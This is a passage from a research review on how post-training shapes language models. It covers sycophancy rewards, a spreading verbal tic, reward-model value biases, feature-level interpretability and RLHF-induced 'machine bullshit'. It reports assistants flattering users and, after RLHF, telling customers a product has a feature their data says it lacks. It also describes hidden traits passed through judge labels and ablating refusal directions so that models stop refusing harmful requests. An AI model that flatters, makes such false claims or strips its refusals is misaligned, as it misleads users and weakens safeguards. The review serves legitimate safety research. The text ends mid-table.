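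More recent evidence from Dolci suggests that the reward for sycophancy can be confined to one subject. In one pair, a user is confused about two thought experiments in quantum physics. The chosen answer opens with "Great questions!" and describes the user's confusion as a sign of deep thinking, while the rejected one starts with the physics. Bhalla and colleagues tested the models on 100 physics prompts padded with fake notation and nonsense equations. On a seven-point scale, praise for the user's question averaged 1.32 after SFT and 2.18 after DPO. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward during training lowered the average to 1.80 at the strongest setting, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

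By contrast, the model already scored high after SFT on 15 tests of general sycophancy, four of them from Sharma and colleagues' work, and DPO changed the scores only slightly. The researchers also found few clearly sycophantic preference pairs outside physics. So most of this model's general sycophancy was in place before preference training. Without scores for the base model, we can't tell how much came from pretraining and how much from the example answers.

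Praise is only one form of sycophancy, and a relatively harmless one. The chosen physics answers may have been better in other ways, with the praise accompanying a good explanation. To penalise sycophancy, a developer has to distinguish agreeing with a false claim from agreeing with a true one and from being polite, but a single sycophancy score may mix all three.

### The goblins

A reward can also favour a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%,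 but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

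The Nerdy instructions alone could explain some of this, since a playful writer might well mention goblins. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reward with no preference should do so in about half. The figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

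Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions. One would expect this if training had multiplied the odds of these words by a similar factor everywhere, including in conversations where nobody had asked for a playful style. The totals could still differ greatly. For example, if a word started at 78 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 per 10,000 others, a fivefold rise would take these to 390 and 5.

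The habit probably spread further through training on the model's own writing. Developers often reuse answers generated during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a rewarded tic can become more common in the next round. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

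OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. As a stopgap, it also gave GPT-5.5 an instruction in Codex to suppress the words.

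The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit is good but circumstantial. The timing, the concentration in one personality and the reward's preference are all consistent with it. Training the same model with and without that reward would be a more decisive test. The closest experiment is by Bhalla and colleagues, who planted traits in 5% of the SFT and DPO data. One trait was mentioning goblins, and the trained model did so in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions, which shows that a small share of the data can spread a verbal tic widely.

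### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can add preferences that come from neither the data nor a designed reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. An earlier study had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

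To check whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency or communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. On 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, both differences reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

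These are relative preferences, and both families rated communion highly. The ten top-scoring words included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama models. The results from a second word list, based on moral concepts, were less clear. For example, the Llama models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma models did for both the best and the worst thing ever, which looks more like a general tendency to favour those words than a judgement about their value.

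Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between agency and communion in the underlying language models. They measured the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to 82 of the nouns, and the pattern appeared in both the base and instruct models. They also used the reward formula in reverse to calculate the hidden reward that would turn a Gemma instruct model into a Llama one. This reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

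Preference data narrows the difference, but by how much depends on the amount of data and the training method. The researchers trained new reward models from a Gemma and a Llama instruct model, with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the difference between the two. That amount did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, which favoured communion even more than Gemma. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was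 designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

These thresholds may not be general. The new reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and training adjusted them through a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the data could change them. The experiments also scored single words and didn't go on to train a chatbot with the reward models, so they don't measure how the gap would affect a chatbot's answers. Still, they show a second way a base model can influence the result of RLHF. It supplies the starting probabilities that training adjusts, and it may also affect the scores used to adjust them.

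### What a judge's labels can carry

An AI judge's preferences could enter the training data even if the answers have nothing to do with those preferences. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with lists of numbers. A student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, received a few numbers in each prompt and wrote five continuations. The judge was another copy of the same model, with an instruction saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

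The researchers calculated how much more probable each list was under the judge with the animal instruction than with a neutral one, without having the judge write an opinion. The list with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained the student on these pairs and asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal.

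The experiment had two controls. In the first, a neutral judge picked the lists, to measure the effect of training on number sequences in general. In the second, the researchers kept the same pairs but swapped the labels, which should push the student away from the animal. The table shows how much DPO training shifted the student's preference for the target animal, compared with the neutral control. The gap is the difference between the shift with the judge's labels and the shift with swapped labels.

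| Animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Gap | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The judge's labels clearly passed on some preference for cats and lions. The student trained with these labels preferred the target animal more strongly than the student trained with swapped labels on 82% of the questions about cats and 96% of those about lions. For pandas the figure was 52%, about chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen lists alone had much smaller effects, with gaps of 1.22 for cats, 2.26 for lions and 1.35 for pandas.

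Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per comparison, but the judge also determined which two of the five lists to use. There are 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected list from five, so the judge's choice amounts to just over four bits. The swapped control mostly resolves this objection, because both students trained on the same pairs of lists and only the direction of the labels could have made them differ.

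The effect was less robust than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that the transfer strengthens over repeated rounds of training, in which the trained student writes new lists for the judge. That happened with SFT, where the gap for lions rose from 2.26 to 3.72, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three animals.

The method of judging mattered even more. Developers usually ask an AI judge to state which answer is better, rather than comparing its internal probabilities under two sets of instructions. When the researchers had the judge pick between two lists this way, the student trained on its labels preferred the target animal more strongly than the swapped student on only 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, the reverse of the expected effect. With a judge that had previously been trained to favour the animal, the figures rose to 84% for lions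 and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The student and the judge were also copies of the same model, which had favoured this kind of transfer in earlier work. Preference labels can carry a trait unrelated to the answers, but so far the clear demonstrations depend on labels taken directly from the judge's internal probabilities.

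## What changes inside the network?

Post-training can change a model's answers by building a new feature, by activating an existing feature in new situations, or by changing how an existing feature affects the output. Establishing which of these happened is harder than comparing the model's text before and after training.

### One equation, several mechanisms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, put these possibilities into a single formula. They approximate the probability that a model shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, as

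P(behaviour) ≈ σ(β · z + τ), where z = Uᵀφ

Here φ is the list of activations for a text, and U is a small set of directions that capture how the activations vary when the model shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call this set a chart. Combining φ with U gives z, the text's position on the chart. The readout strength β sets how much that position affects the output, and τ is a baseline that makes the behaviour more or less likely for every text. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ turns any number into a probability.

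Suppose a network has two activations per text and the chart is the single direction (1, 0). A text with activations (2, 1) then has position 2. With β = 1 and τ = −3, the probability of the behaviour is σ(−1), or 27%. Four different changes would each raise it to 73%:

| What changes | Activations | Chart | Position | β | τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −3 | 27% |
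| Position | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 73% |
| Readout strength | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −3 | 73% |
| Baseline | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 73% |
| Chart | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | −3 | 73% |

Wang and colleagues call a move of the chart "rewriting" and the other changes "reweighting". A new feature would normally show up as rewriting, but the chart may also turn because the behaviour now depends on a different feature that the model already had.

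### Old features in new situations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that post-training mainly affects when existing features become active. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 65,536 features and used 100 of them at a time. They then used the same dictionaries to reconstruct the activations of the matching instruct models, which should have worked badly if post-training had added many new features.

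Dictionaries trained on the base model reproduced only 7–8% less of the variation in the activations when they were transferred to the instruct model. A loss of about 5% appeared when the researchers switched from web text to chat text while still using the base model, and switching to the instruct model added 2–3%. Dictionaries trained directly on the instruct models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

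One possible explanation is that the two models have nearly identical activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and selected the 13–17% of tokens where the cosine similarity between their activations was below 0.9. On these tokens, the base dictionaries still captured much of what was distinctive about the instruct models' activations, but the active features differed between the two models. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, this means they share between about 18 and 67 of them.

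This is good evidence that old features respond to new situations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The overlap figures cover only tokens the researchers chose because the activations differed. A feature that ranks 100th in one model and 101st in the other also counts as a full change. The result doesn't rule out new features either, since 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can combine to approximate fairly well a direction that none of them matches.

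Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma 2 2B as a test case. They looked for dictionary features that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only five of the 64 strongest in the instruct model were also among the 64 strongest in the base model. A combination of the instruct model's 64 affected whether that model refused, while a combination of the base model's 64 had much less effect. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on features that the base model had but did not activate for such requests. But the cosine between the instruct model's combination and the full refusal direction was only 0.51, so the combination accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest may come from other features that the base model already had, or from something that the base dictionary doesn't contain.

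### What public model pairs cannot separate

None of this shows that human feedback caused the drift, because the training stages behind each instruct model differed in objective, data and length. Suppose a company runs SFT for 10,000 steps on code and conversation, then DPO for 500 steps on conversation alone, and a feature for Python error messages changes only during SFT. This could be because imitating answers changes features more than comparing them does, because only the SFT data contained code, or because SFT ran 20 times longer. Comparing the base model with the finished one can't distinguish these explanations.

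Wang and colleagues compared ten public pairs of base and instruct models. Turning up the activations linked to repetitive text had a larger effect on the instruct model in seven pairs and a smaller effect in the other three. The developers trained their models in different ways, some of them undocumented, so the comparison can't show why the pairs differ.

The prompts can also differ. Instruct models are trained with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and these may be absent from a base model's training data. For a comparison in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the researchers had to reword their prompts for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The original wording, "I believe the answer is", relies on "I" meaning the user, a convention the model learns in post-training. They then used the new wording for the instruct model too,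 so that the prompts matched.

The base model may also be an imperfect baseline. In the *Feature Drift* experiments, dictionaries trained on the Qwen2.5 base models worked almost as well on chat text and instruct models. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, comparing a Qwen base model with its instruct version may understate how much learning from conversation changes a model, because much of that learning may have happened during pretraining.

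Comparing versions of a model saved after each training stage can only partly separate the stages' effects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B through post-training on a test of recalling information from the prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400, and the failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe's score for reading the same information from the activations rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The much larger change at SFT than at DPO may partly reflect the order of the stages, because DPO had far fewer failures left to fix. DPO also used different data, which makes the two stages harder to compare.

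### The same base model, trained in different ways

To compare the objectives more directly, Wang and colleagues did their own training on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to show more or less of two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck repeating text. In SFT, the model imitated answers that either showed the behaviour or avoided it, while in DPO it learned from pairs containing one of each. Some DPO runs started from the base model and others from the model after SFT.

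A classifier selected neurons whose activations predicted the behaviour, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy in the base model. The chart consists of the main directions in which these neurons vary together. To compare two charts, the researchers calculated the angles between their directions and averaged the squared cosines. This average, the overlap, is 1 if the charts cover the same directions and 0 if all the directions in one are at right angles to those in the other. The table gives averages over the four runs of each type, followed by the behaviour of models trained to show more of it and models trained to show less.

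| | SFT | DPO from base | DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the base chart | 0.745 | 0.939 | 0.654 |
| Mean angle from the base chart | 25.1° | 7.6° | 32.8° |
| Sycophancy score, trained up / down | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.30 |
| Repetition rate, trained up / down | 0.72 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.94 / 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward optimisation mainly reweights it. They used only DPO for reward optimisation, so the result doesn't directly cover RLHF with a reward model. The lower half of the table also suggests a simpler explanation, that DPO from the base model hardly changed the behaviour. The DPO models trained for more and less sycophancy scored only 0.04 apart, compared with 0.32 for SFT. The DPO model trained to repeat itself even did so slightly less than the one trained not to. DPO used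 a learning rate 20 times lower than SFT and ran for 60 steps, compared with 100 to 600 for SFT. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its geometry under any objective. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO runs that had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

In all four runs, applying DPO after SFT left the chart further from the base chart than SFT alone had left it. In the run that encouraged repetition, the overlap with the base chart fell from 0.69 to 0.60 while the repetition rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. DPO can evidently move a chart when it has a larger effect on behaviour. Developers normally run DPO after SFT, as in these runs.

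SFT may also have changed the model less than the word "rewriting" suggests. Wang and colleagues found that after SFT, the base model's chart was still 81–97% as good as the new chart at separating texts that showed the behaviour from texts that did not. The old directions had become less central to the behaviour, but they still carried most of the information about it.

The average angles also obscure some uneven movement. For the DPO run that encouraged repetition, the reported overlap and distance imply a chart with 25 directions. Replacing one direction completely and leaving the other 24 unchanged would give an overlap of 0.96 and a mean angle of 3.6°, close to the reported 0.960 and 3.59°. Because a classifier chooses the neurons that make up each chart, this result could reflect a single neuron joining or leaving the list rather than a gradual turn of the whole chart.

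If DPO leaves the chart in place, it has to change behaviour through the positions of texts on the chart, the readout strength or the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured positions and readout strength, and their results varied with the behaviour, how they represented the neurons' activity and how they steered the model. In runs that reduced sycophancy, for example, the readout strength rose late in training when they steered individual neurons, but rose much less when they steered along the chart. After DPO from the base model, both quantities usually changed little. The evidence that DPO preserved the geometry is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it changed the model's use of that geometry.

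### Differences between reruns

Training a model twice with the same recipe produces two different networks, so some of the difference between a base model and a trained one is specific to the run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this run-specific difference in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3 1.7B four times with SFT and four times with DPO, for 29 steps each, changing the random seed between runs. For each model, they recorded which features in a middle layer were active together with which features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They defined the distance between two models as the share of all pairs on either model's list that appear on only one of the lists.

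| | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |

SFT moved the network clearly further from the base model than SFT reruns were from each other, and further than DPO moved it in the same number of steps. DPO moved the network about as far from the base model as two DPO runs were from each other. A researcher who compared only one DPO model with the base model could easily have mistaken a peculiarity of that run for a general effect of DPO.

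Some of the change from DPO is probably still common to all the runs, a possibility that Chen and colleagues say their test cannot rule out. If every run had moved in its own random direction, we would expect the reruns to be further from each other than from the base model, and they were not. The experiment was also small. The SFT data had 900 examples of function calls, and both methods trained only a small set of added parameters. Rebuilding a list of pairs on a different type of GPU changed the list about as much as rerunning the training did.

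A broader measure puts DPO on the same side as SFT. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, calculated the effective rank of a model's activations, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along each independent direction, the effective rank is

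exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. In Tülu 3.1 8B, a later version of the Tülu 3 model made from Llama 3.1, the effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell during RLVR.

Li and colleagues note that DPO's loss has the same form as that of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also tends to increase the number of directions in use. The rise in effective rank is compatible with the small chart movements that Wang and colleagues measured, because a chart covers a few dozen neurons linked to one behaviour, while effective rank describes the activations as a whole. But the rise doesn't show whether DPO creates features, because it would occur if the model gained new ones or if old ones became active in more varied combinations.

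### New features, and false ones

The strongest case for new features comes from crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two models, here the base model and the instruct model. The models share one dictionary, but each entry has a separate direction for reconstructing each model's activations. If an entry's direction for the base model has length zero, the concept appears to be new in the instruct model. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work that used crosscoders to find such entries for tool use and apologies.

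The method can produce these entries by mistake. To keep the dictionary sparse, the usual training loss includes a penalty that grows with the lengths of both directions. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the instruct model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a length w that minimises

(s − w)² + λw

where s is the concept's true strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is w = s − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.6, the instruct model's direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base model's gets zero. The concept exists in both models, but it now looks as though post-training created it.

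Minder and colleagues identified this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compares Gemma 2 2B with its instruct version. They also described a second error, in which the crosscoder represents a concept with one entry in the instruct model but with a combination of other entries in the base model. Both errors were common. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of text removed most of the false cases. Some concepts specific to the instruct model remained, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, and manipulating them changed the model's output.

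This fits reasonably well with the refusal results in *Feature Drift*, which come from the same pair of models. Old features accounted for part of the refusal direction, and new ones may account for the rest. We can't tell from either study which stage of Gemma's post-training was responsible.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders in a more controlled comparison. They trained two base models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same mathematics dataset with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so this was RLVR and involved no human preferences. Most features had similar strengths before and after either kind of training. SFT produced many features that looked specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The features most distinctive of SFT appeared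 early and stayed, but those most distinctive of reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

Their crosscoders used the type of penalty that causes false new features, so a feature that SFT had only greatly strengthened could look new. This error probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because it affects both comparisons. The training text also differed, since SFT taught the model to copy a teacher model's full reasoning, while reinforcement learning started from the model's own attempts. The SFT was also harsh enough to lower Qwen2.5 7B's score on a test of commonsense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%, and a gentler version might have altered fewer features.

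Shi and colleagues also tested whether some features that reinforcement learning strengthens could already work in the base model. On questions that only the trained model got right, they found 50 features in Qwen3 4B that were more active after training across five tests. Turning these features up in the base model corrected 21–38% of its wrong answers, depending on the test. Most of these questions had four options, so a change that only made the model guess would correct about a quarter of them. The result for Qwen2.5 7B on science questions is more convincing, because turning up 16 features corrected 56% of the wrong answers. For those questions, at least, the base model seems to have had what it needed to answer correctly without normally using it.

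### Old features with different effects

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), an early and influential study by Lee and colleagues, examined how DPO, a form of preference training, makes a model less toxic. The researchers concluded that the directions responsible for toxic text remained in the network and that DPO had taught the model to bypass them. In terms of the equation, the directions stayed the same while the positions of texts relative to them changed. An unwanted mechanism that survives training in this way could become active again after further training or with an unusual prompt.

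*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang et al., 2025) revised the details by examining the same kind of model neuron by neuron. The old directions did survive, but Yang and colleagues found that reduced activity in the most toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across many other neurons, some of which pushed less towards toxic words and some of which pushed harder against them.

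Sycophancy gives a clearer example of a mechanism that post-training strengthens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model already had heads that retrieve the answer to a question and heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. Post-training amplified the opinion heads and left the answer heads almost unchanged. The post-trained model could therefore give more weight to what the user believes without becoming worse at finding the answer. The comparison covers all of post-training, so some or all of the amplification may have come from training on example answers rather than from human feedback.

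In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied DPO by switching off one component at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for a target behaviour changed. Suppose the model favours the target by a score of 1.0. If switching off one attention head lowers the score to 0.4, that head was supporting the target with an effect of +0.6. If switching off another raises the score to 1.3, that head was opposing the target with an effect of −0.3. They often found both kinds of component acting on the same input, and changing a single component sometimes reversed the outcome. DPO substantially rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but some of them persisted.

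This shows that components affect the output differently after DPO, but not why. The second head's effect might shrink from −0.3 to −0.1 because later layers respond to it less, or because earlier layers now send it different information. A researcher could test these explanations by copying the head's original activations into the trained model and checking whether the effect returns to −0.3.

Most of the controlled evidence on preference training concerns DPO. RLHF with a reward model trains the language model on answers it generates during training, and may change the network differently. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a comparison in which this kind of reinforcement learning made activations more intense and spread them over more of the network's connections, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. RLHF may therefore change the network more than the small changes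 found after DPO suggest.

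## Does the model lose what it knew, or give it less weight?

Suppose a shopping assistant's product data show that a phone doesn't have 5G, but after RLHF the assistant tells a customer that the phone does. Training may have damaged the model's ability to take in or represent the fact, or the model may still represent the fact but give it less weight when answering. The difference matters because a different prompt or a little more training may bring back information that has only lost influence, while lost information has to be taught again. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure whether the model represents the information separately from whether its answer is correct.

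### Facts and truth

Du and colleagues did this with simple factual statements. They compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the developers' instruct models, and with models that other groups had trained from the same bases using only SFT. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training.

The researchers first looked for where in the network a fact affects the answer. Each test paired a true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model saw four worked examples and then judged the statement TRUE or FALSE. Using activation patching, the researchers copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each pushed the answer towards TRUE. The effect came mainly from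 activations at the subject, the object and the last token.

For Llama 3.1, the base model's map had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with both the instruct and SFT maps on all seven sets of statements. One set came from the SFT data, so the maps were similar even for facts used in post-training. The correlations somewhat overstate the match, because the researchers set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, and places that do nothing in either model count as agreement. At individual places, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but nothing suggests that post-training moved the facts elsewhere.

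Du and colleagues next copied activations between the base and post-trained models. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work and that post-training adds new ones. The failures could also mean that the post-trained model holds the same facts in a slightly different form, which the base model's later layers can't use. The more important result holds under either explanation, since a post-trained model can still use what its base model computed.

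The truth direction transferred even better. Du and colleagues computed it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the instruct model's activations, the base model's direction came within four percentage points of the accuracy of the instruct model's own direction in all six tests, and was more accurate in three. The base direction could also steer the instruct model's answers. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete and fully confident reversal of the answer, it scored between 0.66 and 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the instruct model's own direction.

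The base direction classified statements about cities with 81% accuracy in the base model and 96% in the instruct model, so the statements' positions relative to that direction must have changed. Comparing the two models' directions does not reveal this change. Post-training may have pushed true and false statements further apart, or only shifted both groups so that the probe's cut-off separated them better.

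### Refusal and confidence

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it while the model responded to 100 other harmful requests, and added it while the model responded to 100 harmless ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

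| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused (direction removed) | Harmless requests refused (direction added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No change made | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No change made | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
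| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect in the instruct model and was at a large angle to the post-trained directions. But removing it hardly affected refusals in the base model either, so it may be a poor estimate of whatever makes the base model refuse. Adding it to the SFT model, however, made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

The SFT model in this table is a version of Tülu 3, and Meta's instruct model wasn't built from it. Yet removing Tülu's refusal direction from Meta's model cut refusals from 98% to 36%. The two developers used their own data but seem to have produced similar refusal directions. Perhaps both training processes used features that the base model already had but rarely activated for harmful requests, as Galichin and colleagues found for part of the refusal direction in Gemma 2.

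Du and colleagues also looked for why post-training changes a model's confidence, because instruct models are often surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants. They examined a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These have large weights but barely affect which token scores highest. They scale all the scores up or down together, which makes the model more or less certain. The ten clearest examples in the base model largely overlapped with the ten in the post-trained model, and their weights were very similar. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Their comparison rules out a large change in the neurons themselves, but it doesn't show how active the neurons are on a given text, which post-training could have changed.

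### What a model is told and what it claims

A model can keep its truth direction and still say false things. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a setting where they controlled what the model knew. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

In their simulated marketplace, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of features. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied what the table said about the feature the customer wanted: present, absent or not listed. This gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed about the feature. Liang and colleagues ran the test on small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction,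 so the comparison isolates RLHF in a way that public pairs of base and instruct models don't. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the assistant was told | Before: "has it" | Before: uncertain | Before: "lacks it" | After: "has it" | After: uncertain | After: "lacks it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
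| Absent | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

To summarise how closely the claims follow the data, Liang and colleagues use Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For n answers in a table with three rows and three columns,

V = √(χ² / 2n)

Here χ² measures how far the table is from one in which the claims don't depend on the data. In such a table, every row before RLHF would match the average of the three rows, which is 40.1% "has it", 32.5% uncertain and 27.5% "lacks it". For each cell, we square the difference between the actual and expected shares and divide by the expected share. The top left cell gives (0.875 − 0.401)² / 0.401, or 0.56, and the nine cells add up to 1.99. Each row holds a third of the answers, so χ²/n is a third of that, or 0.66. Halving this and taking the square root gives the reported V of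 0.575, apart from rounding. The same steps give 0.269 after RLHF.

V fell partly because the answers depended less on the product data and partly because they piled up in one column. The odds can separate these two changes. Before RLHF, the odds of claiming that the product had the feature were about 52 times higher when it did than when it didn't. Afterwards they were still 21 times higher. The odds of that claim also rose in every row, by a factor of about 6 when the feature was present, 16 when it was absent and 21 when it wasn't listed. Most of the damage therefore looks like a general push towards "yes", which Wang and colleagues' equation represents as a higher baseline. The product data kept much of their influence, but not enough to outweigh that push.

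This is unsurprising given the reward, because a customer who can't check the features will be happier with an encouraging answer. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating.

Liang and colleagues also measured what they call the model's belief by asking a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability the model gave each option. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims, so it is high when claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). They report that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, more than it became confused about it. Positive claims increased most where the measured belief was low.

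The index alone couldn't establish this, since it would also rise if RLHF had scrambled the beliefs and left the claims unchanged, so the conclusion depends on the beliefs having stayed reasonably accurate. The "belief" is also another output, obtained with a differently worded question, and RLHF may have changed multiple-choice answers less than sales advice. A probe trained on the activations would test more directly whether the model still represents the feature as missing while claiming that the product has it. The table already provides some evidence that it does, because the model said "lacks it" 25.8% of the time when the feature was absent and only 5.8% when it wasn't listed.

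The effect was much weaker outside the marketplace. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of misleading language, including "paltering" (using true statements to create a false impression). The table gives the percentage-point increase in each after RLHF. BullshitEval covers 100 assistant roles, and the political test has questions on rights, policies and conspiracy theories.

| | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political test |
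|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
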